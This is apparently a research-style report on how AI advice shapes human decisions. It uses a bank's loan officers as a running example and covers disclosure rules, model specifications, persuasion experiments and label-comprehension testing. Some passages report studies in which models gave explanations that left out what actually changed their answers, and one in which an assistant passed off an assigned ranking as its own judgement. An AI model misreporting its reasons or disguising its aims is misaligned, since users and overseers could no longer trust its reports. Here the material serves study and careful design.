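Of the participants who began without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the advising assistant and 65% of those who had to consult the reflective one. The people who stayed may have been more patient or careful than those who left, and might have made fewer of these errors anyway. The drop-out also shows that more than a third of the people assigned to the reflective assistant preferred leaving to discussing each problem with it. Someone using such an assistant at work, such as a loan officer with forty files to close, can't leave but can type a few words to get past the conversation.

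### Whether disclosure or design should carry the burden

Much of this evidence supports sceptics of disclosure. The warning in the *Science Advances* experiments, the labels in the bookshop and the bank's declared interest all left most of the influence in place. The warning that did weaken it made people's beliefs less accurate. Disclosure also leaves the correction to the person least able to make it. The officer would have to remember the warning on every file and guess how far to adjust, while the vendor could remove a hidden preference for expensive loans once, for everybody.

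Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels and warnings are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating the part of a system that makes recommendations from the part that serves commercial aims, having outsiders audit the system's instructions, and restricting the persuasive techniques it may use. Greubel and colleagues propose a narrower rule for investment products. If two products offer the same benefits and one can never pay more than the other, a firm shouldn't recommend the inferior one unless it documents something about the client that makes it the better choice. They note that disclosure alone is already not enough to satisfy American rules for brokers.

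Such a rule works because anyone can calculate which fund is better. Most loan files have no answer that can be calculated, so a designer who tries to make the system favour the right option has to decide how much default risk is worth taking, which is the bank's judgement to make. Designers may not be able to make the system neutral either. Anthropic's agent made largely the same choices across repeated runs when nobody had told it which to favour, and every screen has to show something first. Designers can also force users to pause, but in the best-known test this did not change overall accuracy.

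The other reply is that a deployer owes its users this information whether or not it changes what they do. Doctors tell patients about the risks of an operation even though nearly all of them go ahead. An officer who knows that the vendor earns more from certain loans can ask for a different system, complain to her manager, or refuse to sign as though the judgement were hers alone. She may also decide that the recommendation is sound and follow it, knowing what the vendor stands to gain. Buijsman and colleagues' argument about authenticity supports this reply, because she can't endorse or reject an influence she doesn't know about. In the bookshop, most people kept to their decision after the full account, but some cared enough about how the chatbot had treated them to change it, which also gives the reply some support.

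This reply is right, but it implies a stricter standard for deployers than they might like. A notice meant to inform people fails if they don't take it in, even if no one expected it to change their behaviour. The bookshop's labels did poorly by that standard, even allowing for the ambiguous question, and the cautions that Wisconsin judges read beside a risk score would need testing as well. The argument also doesn't justify leaving a harmful bias in place. A bank that discovers its system favours the vendor's most expensive loans has a duty to tell its officers and, for its customers' sake, to correct the system.

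## What a conversational assistant should say about its own influence

A loan officer who gets advice from a chatbot can ask it, "Are you steering me?", whereas a screen that shows a credit score can carry only the notices its designers wrote in advance. The chatbot will answer fluently, and she may assume the answer is accurate. Whether she should believe it depends on how well the model can report its own reasons and whether it can detect its effect on her.

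A language model has more ways to influence a loan officer than a score does. Suppose she asks whether a self-employed applicant earns enough for a loan. The assistant might turn this into a narrower question, such as what his average profit was over three years, and she may not notice that it has passed over other ways of measuring income. It then argues for an answer, replies to her objections and, if she asks, gives its reasons. Because the same model writes all of this, the reasons aren't an independent check on the advice.

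### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec* (2025), a set of rules and defaults. The table compares the 21 January 2026 edition of the constitution with the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*.

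| Subject | *Claude's Constitution* | *Model Spec* |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | No influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning | No steering through manipulation, concealment or selective emphasis to serve an agenda of the model's own |
| Balance | Balanced information on contested questions | A fair description of the significant views, as a default |
| Hidden agendas | No hidden aims, and no lies about its reasoning | No aims beyond those its instructions and the *Model Spec* give it, and no pursuit of revenue for OpenAI |
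| User autonomy | Respect for users as adults who can decide what is good for them | As much autonomy for users as is safe and feasible |

Most of these rules forbid improper means of influence, so an assistant can obey them and still influence people a great deal through honest argument, as the agent in Anthropic's experiment with analysts did.

A few passages come closer to requiring an assistant to disclose which way it leans. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer relevant information by default, to be open about its confidence and reasoning, and not to create false impressions through selective framing. Anthropic also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. OpenAI's rule against lying covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. If the choice between two methods decides whether an applicant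 gets a loan, the case for the method the assistant doesn't favor is surely such information.

But neither company plainly tells its models to disclose whenever they favour one of several defensible options. The rules on agendas, manipulation and deliberate withholding fit a model that is pursuing an aim. Training can also produce a lean that nobody intended, as it did in Anthropic's agent when nobody had assigned it a side. It would be odd to call such a lean an agenda, but it could affect a loan officer just as much.

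OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the changes include clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Judging by its title, that section covers what an assistant can do, not what it favours.

A bank that builds its own assistant on one of these models can also change some of the rules. Developers and users may override some of the *Model Spec*'s defaults, and in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* the blogger thezvi lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule in the early 2025 edition. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI promises never to use system messages, the standing instructions given to a model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover instructions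 a bank writes. A bank's claim that its assistant follows the developer's published rules therefore means little unless the bank also tells its officers what it has instructed the assistant to favour.

Published rules also describe how models are meant to behave, and models don't always comply. Anthropic acknowledges this in the preface to its constitution and adds that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. An officer can use the rules to judge what an assistant ought to tell her, but she needs other evidence to know whether it does.

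### Whether a model's stated reasons match what changed its answer

Researchers test a model's explanations much as psychologists test people's. They change something that shouldn't matter, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models began to favour "A" on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

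Later models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

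METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a more encouraging result in August 2025. Its researchers gave a model hints so complicated that it had to work through them in writing to use them, and its written reasoning then nearly always showed that it had used them. An officer's question about two familiar methods is probably more like the simple hints, since a model can prefer one method without a long calculation.

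A model can also misdescribe how it did something when it has no apparent reason to hide it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study similarly gave a mistaken explanation of their choice of stockings.

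Models' self-reports are sometimes accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats, loans or holidays according to randomly generated weights for each feature. The training examples contained only the choices, but when the researchers asked how much each feature mattered, the models' answers tracked the weights. Further training made the reports more accurate. A developer could use the same method to test whether an assistant can describe its own leanings.

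Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests, so the percentages may not apply to the assistant an officer uses. The bank can test its assistant rather than rely on the assistant's description of itself. It can ask the same question in a hundred new conversations, reverse the order of the options in half of them, and count how often the assistant recommends each one. If the assistant recommends the same method 90 times but tells officers that it has no preference, the count is better evidence than the assistant's statement.

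Even an accurate account of the model's reasons would leave out its effect on the officer. The assistant can't know whether she would have made the same choice anyway, because it sees only her messages. If she asks "Did you influence me?", it can only guess, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did, so an honest assistant would reply that it can't tell from the conversation. If the bank has run an experiment, the assistant could add the result, such as how often officers who use it choose the method it favours, compared with officers who decide without it.

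### Opinion, recognition and decision in a study of personalised advice

An assistant that remembers its users can fit its arguments to them. Before recommending a more cautious method, it might remind a loan officer that two of her borrowers defaulted this year. *Annie, Are You Okay?*, published in September 2026, separately measured what people thought of such an assistant, whether they felt influenced by it, and whether they changed their decision.

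The participants were 240 Americans who had invested in shares. They ranked three real but anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The assistant argued for a ranking it had been assigned, but presented it as its own judgment. For half of the participants, it tied every argument to a fact about them, such as their job, income or household. It matched its tone to the participant's personality for half of those people and half of the rest. It used the same evidence about the companies with everyone.

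Matching the tone made no reliable difference to people's decisions. The table shows the effect of using personal details.

| | Without personal details | With personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted its performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
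| Change in willingness to invest, AI's first choice compared with its last | 27.4 points | 27.6 points |

A company that evaluated this assistant by asking users for their opinion of it would have missed its effect on their rankings. But participants did notice when the arguments were tailored to them, and those who heard tailored arguments correctly reported more influence. This is more hopeful than Krügel and colleagues' finding that 80% of their participants denied any influence. The difference may be that participants in this study had talked with the assistant for several minutes and could see its ranking beside their own.

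*Annie, Are You Okay?* concludes that people can recognise influence without resisting it. The study can't really test this, because participants rated the influence after their final decision. Someone who changed her ranking because of the assistant and then reported being influenced was answering accurately. To find out whether recognition protects people, researchers would have to make some participants aware of the influence before they decide and compare them with participants who were not.

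The last row of the table is also easy to overlook after reading the first. Personal details changed the order in which people ranked the companies, but not how far their willingness to invest moved towards the assistant's favourite. A small push can reverse the order of two companies that someone rates almost equally. The choices were also hypothetical, so the study doesn't show that personal details would have changed where anyone put their money.

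The researchers instructed the assistant to remind participants in every group from time to time that the decision was theirs. Among those who heard neither tailored arguments nor a matching tone, 26.7% still changed their ranking. Because everyone was meant to get the reminders, the study can't show what difference they made. But a sentence such as "It's your decision" doesn't tell a user what the assistant is arguing for. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends that an assistant reveal which outcome it favours, whose aim that outcome serves, and how personal information changed its argument.

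### How often people hand decisions to an assistant

People often want an assistant to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, used Claude models to sort the conversations and summarise patterns without exposing individual users' chats.

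Researchers looked for conversations with AI assistants that could lead users to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that isn't their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or does next. In one common pattern, a user repeatedly asks what to write to a partner and accepts the assistant's messages word for word.

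Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,100. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. A moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. There were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted out of line with their values in 0.018%. Those figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to say so.

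The rates depend on a classifier that is hard to check at this level of precision. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. When fewer than one conversation in a thousand is severe, misrating even a few moderate cases as severe would change the result a lot. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the figures as precise.

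The low rate for technical work also doesn't mean that assistants have little influence there. The researchers screened out purely technical use, and they rated the risk of distorted action from help with technical tasks as "none". Anthropic's analysts were doing technical work, so this classifier would probably have rated their conversations harmless. The study measures risky patterns of use, but it has no baseline for what users would have done without the assistant, so it can't measure influence as an experiment would.

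The researchers looked for a trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But users choose whether to leave a rating. If newer models made fewer plain mistakes, users would have had fewer to complain about, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample even if nothing else had changed.

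Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. They also liked conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Their ratings were well below average only where they had apparently acted or judged against their own values, and in many of those conversations they expressed regret. Training an assistant to earn good ratings could therefore reward it for deciding on the user's behalf.

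Sharma and colleagues tested this worry on a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a judgement and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed how often the assistant took over the judgement. On these artificial prompts, training would have neither worsened the problem nor corrected it.

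### Three answers to one question

Suppose a self-employed applicant wants to borrow €170,000. His profits over the last three years were €30,000, €36,000 and €48,000. The bank lends up to four times a person's annual income, and it lets officers use either the three-year average or the latest year. The officer asks the assistant which to use. A one-sided answer might be:

> I recommend using the three-year average, because self-employed income goes up and down, and one good year can make an applicant look safer than he is. His average is €38,000, so he can borrow up to €152,000, and the loan he wants is too large.

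The assistant could instead state its lean and give the best case for the other method:

> I favour the three-year average, €38,000, because one good year may not last. That is the cautious choice, and it means declining this loan. The best argument for using last year's €48,000 is that his profits have risen twice in a row, so the average may understate what his business now earns. He qualifies on that figure. If he has contracts that should keep his income near last year's level, I would use last year's figure.

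Or it could be neutral:

> The bank allows both methods. The three-year average is €38,000, which supports a loan of up to €152,000 and gives less weight to one unusual year. Last year's profit was €48,000, which supports up to €192,000 and gives full weight to recent growth. The choice depends on how likely you think his income is to stay at last year's level.

The one-sided answer doesn't tell the officer that the other permitted method would reverse the outcome. She could decline the loan believing that the applicant's income ruled it out, when the choice of method did. This omission is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule on withholding information. The answer is accurate and the quickest to read, and it would be enough if the bank's policy allowed only the average.

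The officer who reads the answer that states its lean learns which option the assistant favors, what depends on the choice, and what fact would change the advice. She can then ask the applicant for his contracts. She can also test the answer's last sentence as a prediction by adding the contracts to the question and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The bank should run that test before it lets officers rely on such sentences, because models have sometimes described their own reasons badly.

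This answer takes about twice as long to read as the one-sided one, and an officer with forty files may stop after the first sentence and see only one side. The assistant could start with "Both methods are allowed, and they give opposite results here", so that even a hurried reader would know she has a choice.

Mentioning the other side can also be a way to persuade. The assistant in *Annie, Are You Okay?* had instructions to concede a strength of the company it ranked lower and then defend the one it ranked higher. The answer above instead presents the opposing case without rebutting it. Even so, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with opposing arguments suggests that the officer may understand her choice better without making a better one.

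The neutral answer gives the officer the same figures and leaves the judgement to her. That suits an officer who knows the applicant's trade, but it leaves an inexperienced one without the advice she asked for. In BIT's trial, people made some errors less often with an assistant that gave advice than with one that encouraged reflection. Answering every question neutrally would come close to the "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help that Anthropic warns against.

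The neutral answer also influences officers, because it puts the average first and leaves out other possibilities, such as giving recent years more weight. If the assistant would recommend the average to any officer who pressed it, staying neutral hides that recommendation from the officers who don't press.

For a choice like this one, where both methods are defensible and the outcome depends on which the officer uses, the best default seems to be the answer that tells her which method the assistant favors. If that preference comes from the bank's instructions, the assistant should say so too ("The bank has asked me to prefer the average"), because she would otherwise mistake the bank's policy for the assistant's independent opinion. No experiment described so far has compared these three answers, so this recommendation is based on their content, not on measured effects.

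The assistant's answers to individual officers cannot reveal a pattern across the bank. If the assistant favours the average every time and most officers follow it, the bank will in practice have stopped lending on the strength of recent growth, although its policy still permits this. Each officer may fully understand her own case, but only someone who counts the methods used across many files will see the change.

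## Writing the explanation and testing whether users understand it

A bank that has measured how its system changes decisions still has to explain the result to its officers and to the applicants they turn down. None of the experiments described so far tested a complete explanation, so the bank has to assemble one from their findings about its parts and treat it as a draft until it has tested it on its own officers.

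### What an adequate explanation contains

| What to tell the officer | Why she needs it |
|---|---|
| Where the system enters the decision | A recommendation that she reads before the file can shape how she reads the file. |
| What its makers built it to favour, and who gains | If she knows only that someone profits, she can't tell which recommendations to check. |
| By which routes it acts on her | If she thinks influence means obeying advice she disagrees with, she won't notice that she has stopped opening the documents. |
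| How many decisions it changes, against a stated baseline | Without a number she has to guess, and people often guess too low. |
| Whether the changes are improvements, and on which files they are not | If she learns only that the system sways her, she may override it everywhere, including where it is right. |
| What nobody can know about a single decision | Otherwise she may tell an applicant that the system did, or didn't, cause a refusal. |
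| What she can do about it | Otherwise she has to correct for the influence by guesswork. |

The explanation should say how often the system affects decisions with a figure, such as "30 in every 100", rather than a word like "often", because readers turn such words into very different figures. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of the information that comes with medicines. In one, 120 patients taking statins estimated the chance of a side effect at 34.2% on average when the leaflet called it "common", and at 8.1% when it gave the equivalent figure. In another trial, putting the word beside the figure still raised people's estimates, so giving both doesn't solve the problem.

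### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Over six months, the system recommends declining 1,000 applications. The bank shows officers the recommendation for 500 of them, chosen at random, and hides it for the other 500. It then waits two years to see who repays.

| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 |
| Declined | 350 (70%) | 200 (40%) |
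| Approved, and the customer repaid | 141 | 264 |
| Approved, and the customer defaulted | 9 | 36 |

Seeing the recommendation raised refusals by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 36.

The bank can't check a single refusal, but it can judge the extra refusals as a group. The two sets of applications were alike on average, so the 150 extra loans in the right-hand column show what kind of lending the recommendation prevents. They brought 27 more defaults and 123 more loans that customers repaid. Suppose one default costs the bank as much as it earns on ten good loans. Preventing those 150 loans then saved it the profit on 270 good loans and cost it the profit on 123. (This counts only the bank's money, and leaves out what a refusal costs someone who would have repaid.)

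A fifth of the applicants in each group were self-employed. The recommendation raised refusals by 30 points among them too. When officers didn't see it, these applicants received 30 more loans, which led to 28 more repaid loans and only 2 more defaults (5 compared with 3). At ten repaid loans to one default, the recommendation lost the bank money on these applicants. With so few defaults, that could easily be chance, so the bank can say only that it has found no clear benefit.

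### The explanation for the officer

> When you open an application, you see the system's recommendation before the file. The system estimates how likely the applicant is to default within two years and recommends declining if the risk is above 12%, a limit the bank chose to avoid losses. The company that sells the system earns the same fee whatever the system recommends. In a test, we hid a randomly chosen half of the recommendations to decline. Officers declined 70 of every 100 such applications when they saw the recommendation and 40 when they did not, so seeing it led to about 30 more refusals per 100 (probably between 24 and 36). They also opened the applicant's documents in only 60 of every 100 files when they saw it, compared with 85 when they did not. For applicants with an employer, about 21 of every 100 extra refusals prevented a default, and 79 turned away someone who would have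 repaid. This still saves the bank money, because one default costs us as much as we earn on ten good loans. For self-employed applicants, the figures are about 7 and 93. These come from few cases, but so far we have found no clear benefit. Nobody can tell whether the recommendation changed your decision on a particular application, and you can't find out by thinking back, so we ask you not to tell an applicant that it did or that it did not. If the applicant is self-employed, we ask you to press "Hide" and record your own decision before you look at the recommendation. We also ask you to open the documents on every file before you sign. You may decide against the recommendation, and we will not count that against you.

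The instruction to decide first covers only self-employed applicants because people who record their own view first follow advice less, whether the advice is right or wrong. For applicants with an employer, the bank has reason to keep the advice's effect on decisions.

These officers already knew the system well, so the figure of 30 may understate its full effect. The bank could add a sentence about this if it had figures from before the system arrived. At launch, the bank would also have no repayment figures, so the fourth paragraph should then say that nobody yet knows whether the extra refusals are worthwhile.

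### The explanation for the applicant

The applicant needs the reasons for the refusal as well as the system's part in it, and she cares about one decision, her own.

> We have declined your application for a loan of €12,000. One of our officers made this decision after seeing your application and a computer system's recommendation to decline it. The officer's main reasons were the two payments you missed last year and your existing debts of €9,000. The system estimated how likely you are to default, using your income, your debts and your repayment history. It did not use the letter you sent about your parental leave, which the officer read. The system's recommendations affect our decisions. Out of every 100 applications that it recommends declining, our officers decline 70 when they see the recommendation and 40 when they do not. We cannot tell whether the recommendation changed the decision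 on yours. If any of this information is wrong, please send us a correction. You can also ask for a new decision from a second officer, who will not see the recommendation or the first decision. This is free, and you have 30 days to ask.

The offer of a second decision lets her act even though nobody can answer her question. It may also lead the bank to make more loans than it expects. Officers approve 60 in 100 such applications without the recommendation and 30 with it. If all 70 refused applicants asked for a second decision made without the recommendation, at least 30 of them (43%) would get a loan.

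For applicants with an employer, those new loans would on average lose the bank money. The bank could reasonably limit the offer to self-employed applicants and tell the others plainly that it wants its officers to take the recommendation into account. The bank's lawyers may also dislike the letter because the figures could help show that the bank draws strongly on the system.

### What to leave out when space is short

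The officer's explanation would fill a screen, and an officer with forty files to close may not read it. Studies of medicine labels and guides support that worry. Catlin and Brass (2018) report in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* that only 42% of people in one study said they read the whole label when they first take a nonprescription medicine. Yang and colleagues describe an audit of 185 Medication Guides, which American pharmacies hand out with some prescriptions. The guides averaged 1,923 words. When researchers tested 449 patients on such guides, the average score was 52.7%. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also raises the possibility that people notice an explanation without taking in its content, based on its authors' own experience with chatbots that list sources.

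Shorter versions are easier to understand, but they may not help people make decisions. In a randomised study of 1,397 adults that Yang and colleagues reviewed, people understood two one-page designs better than a four-page guide but were no better at applying the information to a decision. Shortening an explanation can also reduce understanding if it leaves out parts of the system. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation* (2018), a survey of research on explainable AI, cites a study in which users' understanding depended more on how much of the system an explanation covered than on how precisely it described each part.

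The bank should keep whatever would do most harm if an officer got it wrong. Beside a recommendation to decline, there might be room for this:

> Officers decline 70 in 100 of these applications when they see this recommendation, and 40 in 100 when they don't. If the applicant is self-employed, decide before looking at the recommendation, because we have found no clear benefit from it in these cases.

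This version keeps the size of the effect, its baseline, the files where it may do harm, and the action to take. It can leave out where the recommendation appears, because the officer can already see that. Her training can cover the other ways the system influences her, as well as the vendor's fee if it is the same for every recommendation. If the vendor earned more from certain loans, that should appear on the screen for those loans. In the applicant's letter, the sentence about what nobody can know should be among the last cut, because it answers the question the applicant is most likely to ask.

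The full version can sit behind a link, under headings an officer would think to look for. In a test of three European medicine leaflets, people found only 75% of the topics they were looking for but understood about 90% of what they found. A summary at the top may not help. In a comparison with 80 people, readers liked having a summary, but they didn't find or understand more with it.

### How the FDA tests drug labels

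American law requires the information on a drug's label to be "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual". When a company wants to sell a medicine without a prescription, no doctor will explain it to the buyer, so the FDA sometimes requires the company to test whether ordinary people understand the label. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) describes how to run these tests, and a bank could use most of the same method.

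Before the study, the company picks the few messages that would do the most harm if people misunderstood them, and sets a target comprehension rate for each. A message passes only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is above its target, so a small study is unlikely to pass by luck. The participants include people who read poorly, and they all keep the label in front of them because the FDA wants to test whether they can use it, not memorise it.

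The questions describe a person and ask what that person should do. In one of the FDA's examples, John has diabetes and would like to take the drug, and the interviewer asks whether that is okay or not okay. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of being right, so the interviewer then asks, "Why did you say that?" The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, since people who don't know tend to pick it because it sounds responsible. A loan officer would be drawn to "use my own judgement" for the same reason.

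In 2018, the FDA ran such a study itself, on a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* describes interviews with 710 people, a third of whom had low literacy. Each participant talked through what they would do for a friend who had overdosed, then answered questions about imaginary cases. Six of the eight main messages passed. "Call 911 immediately" did not, although 90.3% of participants understood it, because the lower end of the confidence interval was 87.9%, below the 90% target. The full sequence of checking the person, giving the first dose and calling 911 was understood by 81.1% of participants, fewer than understood any of those steps alone.

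The FDA approved the wording anyway, noting that the result was close and the scoring was strict, and asked companies to look for a clearer way to tell people to call 911. That seems sensible for a drug that saves lives, but a bank would be judging its own explanation and might accept every near miss. It should decide before the test what it will do if the result falls just short.

People may understand a drug's label and still wrongly decide that they can take it. For lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, over 90% of participants understood what the drug treats and how to take it. But Catlin and Brass report that in a later study, only 3 of the 209 people who believed they could start taking it at once met every condition on the label. Companies therefore also test whether people can tell if a drug is right for them and whether they use it correctly at home. The FDA has separate guidance on the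 first kind of test, *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013).

### How researchers measure understanding of AI

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) separates several questions that are easily confused: whether an independent expert using a checklist would call the explanation good, whether users find it satisfying, whether they understand the system, whether they trust and rely on the system to the right degree, and how well the person and the system perform together.

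The third is about the user's mental model, her understanding of how the system works. Researchers test it by asking her to predict what the system will do or when it will fail, or to explain the system in her own words. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines an explanation's effectiveness as how accurately the user's mental model matches the thing explained, and its time efficiency as how quickly she forms that model.

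A bank can use both definitions if it applies them to the system's influence instead. It then has to ask the officer what she and her colleagues would decide without the recommendation, and compare her answer with what they decided when the bank hid the recommendation.

### A test for the loan officers

Suppose that the 1,000 invented applications went to 50 officers, who each decided ten with the recommendation and ten without it. Before they read the explanation, the bank asks them how many decisions in 100 the system changes. It is best to ask this in two parts:

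> Of 100 applications from the test period that the system recommended declining, how many would you have declined if you had seen the recommendation, and how many if you had not?

Subtracting the second answer from the first gives the officer's estimate of the effect. A single question about "changed" decisions would be shorter, but some officers would include files they reread without changing their decision, which the experiment didn't count.

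If the mean estimate rises from 5 before the explanation to 24 after it, the gap to the measured 30 shrinks from 25 points to 6. That would be a large gain in influence awareness, but the bank should also check the spread of the answers. If half of the officers answered 0 and the other half 48, the mean would still be 24, even though hardly anyone had understood.

Officers can also copy the 30 from the page without believing that it applies to them, so the bank should ask the same two questions about their colleagues. The bank measured the decisions of these same 50 officers, and each had the same number of files, so their estimates for themselves would average 30 if they all judged themselves correctly. An average of 30 for colleagues and 10 for themselves would show that they had read the figure but made an exception of themselves.

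The bank can't mark one officer's estimate right or wrong, because with ten files of each kind, the 95% interval around her own measured effect is roughly 40 points either way. But the bank can compare groups, and it should give half the officers only the usual account of the model's inputs and accuracy, as a comparison group. Some officers will give a higher estimate the second time just because the first question made them think, and the comparison group shows how much of the rise is due to that.

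The bank then needs to know whether officers can apply the explanation to cases it doesn't mention. The bank can ask them the kind of question the FDA uses, let them look at the explanation as they answer, and ask "Why do you say that?" after each answer.

| Question | A correct answer |
|---|---|
| An applicant asks Ana whether the system caused his refusal. What should she tell him? | Nobody can know that about one application. She can give him the figures for applications like his. |
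| Ben thinks carefully about every recommendation and often disagrees. Could the system still influence him? | Yes. For example, he may open fewer documents. |
| Carla decides to approve more of the applications that the system recommends declining, whoever the applicant is. What do you think of her plan? | It will probably cost the bank money on applicants with an employer. |
| A self-employed plumber applies for a loan. What should Dan do first? | Hide the recommendation and record his own decision. |
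| The seller of another system says that officers agree with it on 90 files out of 100. How many decisions does it change? | The figure doesn't show this. Officers might have decided most of those files the same way without it. |

The plumber question mostly tests reading. The last question is the hardest because the officer must apply the idea of a baseline to a system she has never seen.

Each question should have its own target, since a good average can hide a failure on the most important question. With 50 officers and a target of 80%, the FDA's rule requires 46 correct answers. If 45 officers answered correctly, the score would be 90%, but the lower confidence limit would be about 78%, below the target.

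The bank can also ask officers how they think the AI influenced them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants said after each case which of eight patterns applied, such as whether the AI had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. People who saw a recommended treatment reported both more often than people who saw other kinds of advice. The bank can compare officers' answers with its logs. If an officer says that the recommendation didn't change how she read a file, but the log shows that she never opened the documents, she may not have noticed its influence.

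### Whether decisions improve

Officers who pass all of these tests may still decide exactly as before. To find out, the bank can give the explanation to a randomly chosen group of officers, keep hiding some recommendations from all officers, and compare how much seeing a recommendation changes decisions among those who got the explanation and those who didn't.

A smaller effect isn't a success in itself. In the invented example, the bank would like the effect to shrink for self-employed applicants, if further figures confirm that it does no good there, and to stay near 30 points for applicants with an employer. If officers instead became warier of every recommendation, the effect for applicants with an employer might fall to 15 points. For every 400 of their applications, the bank would then make 60 more loans, with about 12 more defaults and 48 more customers who repaid. At ten to one,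 that would be worse than before, even though the officers would understand the system's influence better and be freer of it.

For this experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the effect from 30 points to 20, the bank would need about 730 applications in each of four groups, or 2,900 in all, and more if officers differ a lot from one another. Detecting the same fall among the self-employed alone would take about five times as long, because they make up a fifth of the applicants. A small bank will have to use test files instead, such as old applications whose outcome it knows, though officers may take more care when they know it is a test.

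Officers should work through the test files silently. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had 11 people talk aloud while they made AI-assisted decisions. Their preferences among explanations differed from those of people who had done the same task quietly online. The researchers suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. Having people talk through a label, as the naloxone participants did, is a good way to find out what they can understand, but it may make their everyday decisions look more careful than they are.

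### Results that look like success

Officers may say they liked the explanation and found it clear. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, and an empty explanation can produce that feeling. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age for someone to start drawing an American state pension. After each practice case, a third got a useful explanation, for example that a person who will live long should start later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got an empty one, for example that starting at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The rest got no explanation.

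In the test that followed, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty explanations and 2.9 for those who had read none. The two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI. People who were more satisfied with the practice session did tend to make smaller errors, but their satisfaction was more closely related to how well they had done than to which explanation they had read. Officers might well be content with "The system supports your judgement and does not replace it", which is the same kind of empty explanation.

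Users' sense that they have noticed something is also weak evidence that they understand it. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a tool that shows people what an AI contributed to their joint work. Several users were surprised by how much the AI had decided without being asked, and one said the tool made her "more cognizant of the work" that such systems do unseen. She may be right, but her comment doesn't show whether she could now estimate the AI's share more accurately.

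Users can trust and prefer an explanation that leaves them less able to catch the AI's mistakes than another would, so a bank that lets its officers vote on explanations may choose the wrong one. In online experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain level, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four similar meals. People trusted the AI more with the list, and 63% preferred it. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the list and 63% of the time with the similar meals.

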